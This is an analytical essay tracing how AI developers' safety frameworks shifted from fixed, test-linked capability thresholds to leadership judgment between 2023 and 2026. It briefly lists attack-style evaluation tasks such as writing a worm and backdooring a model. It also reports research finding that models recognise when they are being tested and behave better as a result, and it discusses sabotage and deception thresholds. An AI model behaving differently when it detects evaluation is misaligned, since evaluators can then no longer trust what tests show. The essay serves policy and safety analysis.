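# Why frontier AI developers moved away from fixed, test-linked capability thresholds

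## What the developers first promised and what replaced it

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out how it will manage the most severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. The frameworks are voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

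In the early frameworks, developers made if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay. X is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. A threshold is fixed if the developer sets its wording and consequence before the model exists and intends to apply both as written. It is test-linked if a specified result on a named test counts as crossing it. The alternative is discretionary judgment, in which company leaders weigh all the evidence without deciding in advance what any result will require. Between 2024 and 2026, the developers moved a long way towards discretionary judgment in a series of steps, though some parts of the frameworks moved much further than others.

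### The design of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a degree of danger with a set of precautions. ASL-1 covered systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker, including Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. The scheme concerned catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

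A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. One was through misuse, if access to the model would substantially raise the risk that somebody deliberately caused a catastrophe. This kind of help is called uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the tools and information available without it. Anthropic gave search engines and textbooks as examples of this baseline and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. It had described the misuse threshold in words but had not finished a test for it, and was still working out with biosecurity experts which threats to test for.

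A model could also reach ASL-3 through autonomy, and Anthropic tied this threshold to a test score. It listed five tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. The model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that stole access keys, write a worm that spread to undefended machines, plant a backdoor in an open-source language model, break into a server through a flaw in its database queries, and add a feature to a common web-programming library. It got ten tries at each task, with a computing budget of roughly $1,000 per try. One success in ten counted as a pass, because Anthropic reasoned that someone could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. A model met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to replace them.

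Tests take time, and a model in training can cross a capability threshold between two of them, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. It promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have needed to reach the same performance without better methods. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the point where the tests triggered and the point of real concern. For example, if real danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units might not trigger them, but it would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

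Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, Anthropic had to run automated misuse detection, and the system had to withstand at least "many dozens of hours" of attacks per topic by world-class experts without giving them seriously dangerous help.

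Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause training or hold back a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the matching precautions, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

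Even then, the scheme left room for judgment. When a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests and resume training. But it first had to amend the published policy, which required board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. The company therefore had to argue in public for resuming training before it could do so.

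OpenAI (2023) combined the same elements differently. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy), both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute, a stricter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. The summary praises the framework's structure but withdraws most of that praise after concluding that the thresholds might be too high to be useful.

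Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It planned "early warning" tests that would trigger before a model reached one, and aimed to run them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a test triggered, the company would draw up a response plan for that case. If safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing the threshold without them. So its 2024 text left more to judgment than Anthropic's did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nonetheless found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three frameworks. METR is the non-profit that advised Anthropic on the first policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

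The developers gave several reasons for binding themselves in this way. Anthropic later described its policy as a forcing function, meaning that a public goal would push the company to finish difficult work that needs sacrifices from several teams and can conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also described the 2023 text as a prototype for other companies and a possible source of good practice for regulators. OpenAI expected that working through the process would improve its understanding of what catastrophic risk from models looks like in practice. None of these aims strictly needs a fixed threshold, but a forcing function relies heavily on one, because a team under pressure to ship has little reason to finish a safeguard if the company can decide afterwards that the model did not require it.

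### Four parts that can loosen separately

A developer can loosen an if-then commitment in four ways. It can change the test, keeping the threshold but deciding later what counts as evidence that a model has crossed it. It can reword the threshold so that a model that would have crossed the old one does not cross the new one. It can change the safeguard, either by requiring less or by replacing a list of measures with a goal. Or it can withdraw the promise to delay, keeping the test, threshold and safeguard in its written policy but no longer committing to stop if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is in place.

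A company that has lost faith in its tests has a reason to rewrite them, but that alone is not a reason to give up its promise to wait. Worry about rivals alone would give it a reason to drop the promise, but not to rewrite the tests.

### October 2024: the preset tests go

Anthropic's first large revision, version 2.0 of 15 October 2024, changed all four parts, the test most of all. Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case has four elements: a map of the most likely routes to harm, tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and an informal forecast of how results would change before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible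 Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the case succeeds. Anthropic said that preset tests could miss new risks or trigger too soon, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The new rule was stricter than the old one in one respect. Under the 2023 text, the lower safeguards applied until a test result triggered the higher ones. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Applying a threshold's safeguards because a crossing cannot be ruled out, rather than because one has been found, is called precautionary activation. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might spend a substantial period in the grey zone, where tests no longer show that risk is low but do not yet show that it is high. Unlike the old scoring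 rule, the new rule specified what to do in that zone, but the outcome depended on whether two executives thought an argument was good enough.

The autonomy threshold, the only one with a score, became a checkpoint that no longer automatically triggered ASL-3 safeguards. A model that could handle a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not warrant those safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. The weapons threshold now described a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain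 and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

By then Anthropic had already replaced the five placeholder tasks. In a review of the policy's first year, on its public page of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had done so without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain run tests that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. These lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded mostly by relaxing the rules, extending the three-month interval to six months and dropping the numerical buffer.

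On safeguards, Anthropic moved from listing measures to describing outcomes. It replaced the "many dozens of hours" of expert attack with a demonstration that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help. It noted that the policy did not set the number of hours or the criteria for passing. It also replaced a duty to keep records of ASL-3 use for at least 30 days with any "necessary" retention of logs. Whether the new wording requires less depends on who judges the outcome. A determined company could do more under it, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when a company was doing less.

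Anthropic kept its promise to delay but softened it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights only if those measures failed, which it expected to be rare. It would still pause the training of any equally or more capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

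### 2025: three developers revise

Google DeepMind published a second version in February 2025. It replaced the 2024 text's numbered levels of deployment safeguards with a procedure in which the company builds safeguards suited to the threshold, writes a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting), and has a corporate governance body judge the case before general release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the developers' plans, quotes the rule for the earlier step: once a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. A test result therefore triggers a review but does not determine its outcome. The second version also added a threshold for models that might deceive their overseers.

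Anthropic's version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, mostly made thresholds more detailed. It added a second weapons threshold, for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. It required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a model that dramatically accelerated progress, and required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. But in version 2.1 Anthropic also gave up its 2023 promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level, and promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it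 upgraded its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised next, on 15 April, replaced the four-step scale with two thresholds, High and Critical, and cut the tracked categories to biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), in Fortune, reported that persuasion was no longer tracked. Autonomous replication, the ability that Anthropic's scored threshold of 2023 covered, moved to a list of subjects for further research. The framework required safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical. At Critical, OpenAI was also to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

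People who compared the two OpenAI texts disagreed about how much this mattered. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a strengthening, with clearer requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and praised the attention to risks from models used inside the company. But it noted that the safeguard sections set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* described the loss of the two lower grades as a drawback. Those grades had triggered little, since every serious model was at least medium by then, but they had let outsiders track how close a model was getting to the dangerous end of the scale. The criticism about assurance matters more here, because the people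 applying the framework can decide what "sufficiently" means, while the 2023 rule at least made a model's release depend on a published grade.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind made smaller revisions the same year. On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand; the earlier text had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting past the model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The change clearly loosened one safeguard, but for a reason specific to that safeguard. Google DeepMind instead expanded its framework in September. Its third version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments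 of models that could speed up AI research.

### February 2026: the promise to pause

Anthropic broke with its earlier approach on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) split its old commitments into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will advocate and try to meet but "cannot commit to following" alone.

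Anthropic put most of the demanding safeguards on the list of recommendations. Earlier versions had specified future levels of protection, but Anthropic now called lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It asks instead for a strong argument that, for instance, using or stealing a model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It describes security against theft by states, at a level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, only as something the industry would likely need. Anthropic also wrote that it could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. This completed the move away from preset tests that it had begun in 2024.

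Anthropic also merged its two AI research thresholds into one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously used this measure to make the upper threshold concrete. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the requirement to write an affirmative case at that point. It set separate thresholds for novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and added one for sabotage by AI systems. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which it had kept under assessment without ever setting a threshold. Anthropic did not explain these removals in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

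The change that drew the most attention was the end of the general promise to pause. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 had opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk at acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He stressed that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had an escape clause that let it relax commitments if rivals went ahead without similar ones. He is right about the clause, but Williams and Freund also quote him calling the old commitments to pause "implied", which understates the 2023 text, where Anthropic explicitly committed to pause.

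Anthropic's policy still includes a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then waits until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic then waits until it can do the same.

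Both situations concern only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by the threshold for automated research. If a model crosses a biological weapons threshold but not the automated research threshold, Anthropic does not promise in the policy to delay it, but plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in place. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not carry out that plan. They also think that dropping the general promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted that it would ever pause.

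### The later versions of 2026

The remaining promises to delay depend on the definition of a highly capable model, so the rewordings that followed matter more than their modest presentation suggests. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 2 April, gave two ways to cross the automated research threshold. The first was for models to be able to replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Anthropic explained that if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity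 would be a much lower bar, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress.

On 8 July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raised the second bar. Progress must now run at twice the rate expected without AI's help and also at twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help, measured over at least three model generations. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools did an enormous share of the work but the overall pace of progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and it admits that this has been hard to define in measurable terms. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but a model that might have met the April wording can fail to meet the July wording, and the promises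 to delay then do not apply to it.

In 2024, one trigger for stronger safeguards was a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher. By April 2026, the nearest equivalent was a model that could do the jobs of all of Anthropic's researchers.

Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the February version, the threshold was significant help to threat actors towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whose expertise is now the main obstacle. The change is hard to call a loosening or a tightening overall, because the harm required fell to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, while the description of the ability became narrower and more exact.

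| Anthropic's revision | Test | Threshold wording | Safeguard | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Affirmative case replaces preset tests | Autonomy becomes a checkpoint; AI research added | Outcomes replace listed measures | Interim measures come first |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define next level's tests early | State weapons programmes added; AI research split in two | More detail for AI research | Unchanged |
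| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Unchanged |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No advance detail on evaluations | AI research merged; sabotage added; nuclear and radiological removed | "Strong argument" recommended to industry | General promise removed; two conditions remain |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Unchanged | AI research redefined | Unchanged | Freedom to pause in other cases made explicit |
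| 3.2, April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged; more power for the Trust over outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unchanged | Novel weapons redefined | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged | AI research bar raised | Unchanged | Narrower, through the definition |

OpenAI kept its 2025 framework longer. When it published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported two events behind the wider changes in safety practice announced that day: OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts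 AI models.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use: containment during research, testing and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse after release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

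OpenAI's change differs from Anthropic's in when it can delay work. This kind of documentation requirement applies to every frontier run, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so work can stop more often than under the 2025 rules. Adequate documentation is much less clearly defined than a threshold was. Tests and thresholds therefore matter less, and whoever reviews the argument decides whether to wait.

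### What stayed, and the explanations on offer

Anthropic weakened its promises about models it had not yet built, but it kept its existing protections. The classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related content, the access controls and the ASL-3 security measures all remained in February 2026, and the company committed to keeping or improving them regardless of what its rivals did.

The new version also added duties that earlier ones lacked. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to proceed if it rests heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's model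 adds to what other developers' models already pose. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade its own progress against them. Williams and Freund value both the reports and the roadmap, but note that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning from these documents than from anything it published in 2023, but they have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

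There are four possible explanations for this change, and more than one can be true. The tests may have become too weak to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so developers could no longer apply rules based on them. Competition and the money that depends on each release may have made a promise to stop too hard to keep. Some safeguards, especially security against state spies, may be more than any company can deliver alone. Developers may also have wanted to avoid precise promises that the law would enforce against them.

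## The explanation from weak tests

Anthropic gave this explanation in its February 2026 statement on version 3.0, where it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, because the science of testing was not good enough. In biology, for example, Anthropic said its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue that the risk was high.

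Anthropic had already complained about preset tests when it dropped them in October 2024. It added in the change log for that revision that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a safety buffer a test needed. It had also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for this explanation. He says the grey zone could be vast, extending to the point where a developer could convince most people that risk is high. He helped design the early frameworks, and he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous. Models would have had to cross that line early enough for a pause to prevent harm, but late enough for other people to believe the warning. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the company still lacked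 compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

### What a cheap test can rule out

Tests that are easy to run work by ruling models out. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. A model that lacks even one of these skills is unlikely to be able to mount such an attack, so one failed test is strong evidence that the model is below the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model in February 2026, reports that every earlier model had fallen short on at least one of the three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, was not consistent enough.

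GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but OpenAI did not conclude that it could carry out a severe attack, calling success on them "necessary but not sufficient". One test consists of competition puzzles, which follow scripted attack paths. Another covers only flaws in web applications. The third uses a simulated network with no defenders and less of the clutter that makes a real network hard to navigate. The tests could rule out the capability in earlier models, which had not passed all three, but could not confirm it in GPT-5.3-Codex.

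Any test that is cheaper than the real activity leaves something out. This matters little while models fail, since a model that cannot break into an undefended network will not break into a defended one. Once models pass, testers need to know how they handle the missing parts. Finding out requires live defenders, real laboratories or people with the relevant skill, which takes money and months. By the time results arrive, the developer may have a stronger model, as happened with a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

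Two tests in the same field can also give opposite results. OpenAI gave its models 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, and every model it tested beat the median expert score of 22.1%. It also gave them 108 open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, and every model scored below the median expert's 42%. If OpenAI had tied its biology threshold to expert performance on one test, whether the models reached the threshold would have depended on which test it chose. It was already treating these models as High in biology as a precaution.

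### Why the uncertainty has grown

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In February 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval was so wide. The test suite had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, the human time for many of the long tasks.

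The top of the range is about 12.5 times the bottom, or a little over three and a half doublings. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, if the top stayed about 12.5 times the bottom, a developer that acted when the top of the range reached a threshold would act nearly eleven months before one that waited for the bottom to reach it.

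Tests also become too easy for newer models. METR expanded its suite in January 2026 because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Changing the tasks also changes the measurement. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the expanded one, and METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A company that had defined a threshold as a score on the old suite would have had to choose an equivalent score on the new one.

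The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasters can tolerate these problems because they mostly need the trend, but a capability threshold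 applies to the level of one particular model.

Saturation makes a pass less informative. A failure can also mislead, because a score depends on how hard testers try to draw out an ability, a process researchers call elicitation. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking seemed to do worse than the models around it because it refused or sidestepped 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. An attacker who got past the refusals would have found a more capable model than the raw score suggested. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Other gaps are harder to correct. OpenAI ran the protocol test without web browsing so that the model couldn't look up the answers, although a real user could well have web access.

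Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported using AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which probe how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability tests, which probe what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. METR had already reported that models typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. This is a serious problem for a threshold such as Anthropic's on sabotage, which depends partly on what a model would do. It is less clearly a problem for biology thresholds, where the danger would be a model that deliberately underperforms. Neither METR publication reports a model hiding a weapons-related skill.

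### The case of AI research

These difficulties matter most for AI research, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated research. In November 2026, METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The following details come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

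No program can score such a task, so a pass mark would depend on the people grading it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. They are also the tasks that matter for full automation, such as choosing a research direction, and it is harder to check whether a direction is good than whether code runs.

METR had also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up software developers, using randomised trials, but by February 2026 it considered that method unreliable. The trials had become less accurate as AI became more useful. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Many also ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was a less reliable measure of the speedup.

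The closest thing to a direct test of Anthropic's research threshold came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

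Anthropic's July wording requires, among other things, that progress run at twice the rate expected without AI's help. Suppose that capabilities advanced by one unit a year in the earlier period and advance by two units a year now. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra unit, progress without it would be almost 1.5 units a year, so AI has raised the rate by about a third. If AI accounts for all of the extra unit, it has doubled the rate, which meets this part of the threshold. The central estimate is therefore compatible with either meeting or missing this part of the threshold, even before allowing for the wide range around the estimate or for the help that AI already gave in the earlier period.

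METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The answer was unclear even though the threshold was numerical and METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the ambiguity for its own convenience. However, other outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

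### Would a more cautious trigger have worked?

So there is a strong case that developers could no longer rely on a fixed test score to show that a model was dangerous. But that does not explain why a developer would drop its promise to delay. It could have kept a conservative trigger and treated a model as though it had crossed the threshold once tests could no longer rule out danger. This rule only requires tests that can rule out danger, which cheap tests are good at.

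OpenAI called the pass marks on its three cybersecurity tests "canary thresholds". When GPT-5.3-Codex met them all, OpenAI applied the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed it to activate safeguards as a precaution.

Saturation doesn't undermine a conservative trigger, because the trigger goes off before models saturate the test. Poor elicitation and test awareness are more worrying, since they could stop it from going off. But a developer can compensate by making the rule stricter, either by setting the trigger lower or, as OpenAI does, by counting refusals as passes.

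Replacing the rule with leadership's judgment does not remove the weakness in the tests either. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) studied the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI and found that they tend to present a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the argument. A safety case for an AI model that rests mainly on a failure to find danger has the same problems as the tests. Leaders can at least weigh conflicting results together, such as OpenAI's two biology scores, which a single pass mark does not allow. That is a good reason to prefer judgment when interpreting the evidence, but it is not a reason for or against waiting when the evidence is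 unclear.

Defenders of the change reply that false alarms damage a company's credibility and use up resources. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm, and that rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic likewise wrote that its own uncertainty left it with a weak public case for other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky also argues that burdensome safeguards with modest benefits pull safety staff away from more important work, encourage people to meet the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, and turn others against safety policies in general.

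The strength of this reply depends on what a developer has to do when the alarm goes off. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards, and Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. If either company acted too early, it paid for some unnecessary filtering and security and inconvenienced some users. A false alarm is far more damaging when the developer cannot build the required safeguard and has to stop. An unnecessary eleven-month stop while rivals keep training could lose the company its place at the frontier, whereas eleven months of unnecessary filtering would only be an expense. Weak tests make an unnecessary stop more likely, but the stop is so damaging because rivals keep training and the safeguards are hard to build.

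The complaint about resources is valid for testing schedules, but Anthropic addressed it in 2024 by testing less often, without dropping its promise to delay.

Karnofsky has a better argument, which connects weak tests to the promise to delay through their effect on the people doing the assessment. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. When the evidence is ambiguous, there is usually a defensible reading that avoids a pause, and people with a lot at stake will be drawn to it.

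But he was describing work under the rules of 2024 and 2025, when executives judged whether the case for a model was good enough. A preset trigger leaves less room to skew the result, though some of the pressure would presumably move to the choice of tests, which the 2023 policy let Anthropic rewrite. The distortion he describes comes from combining wide discretion with a severe consequence. A company could reduce it by limiting either one, and Anthropic removed most of the consequence while keeping the discretion.

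In version 3.0, Anthropic also suggested a middle course, without committing to it. It said it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards attached. A false alarm at such a threshold would be much less disruptive than a pause.

Better tests might still have changed the outcome, because a pause backed by conclusive evidence would have been more likely to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a combination of unclear evidence of risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that would be very hard for one company to deliver alone.

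## Why claims about uplift resist a fixed line

Developers mostly defined weapons thresholds by uplift, which depends on the model, who is using it, what they are trying to do, and what they could have used instead. Tests of what a model knows measure only the model, so better tests would not be enough to show whether it has crossed a threshold.

### What the definition requires

For a given group of people and a given task:

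uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

Here P is the probability that a member of the group succeeds. If 10% succeed with the model and 5% without it, uplift is 5 percentage points. Some researchers report a ratio instead. By that measure success has doubled, but it would also double if it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. A threshold defined as "significant" help doesn't specify which measure to use or how much uplift counts.

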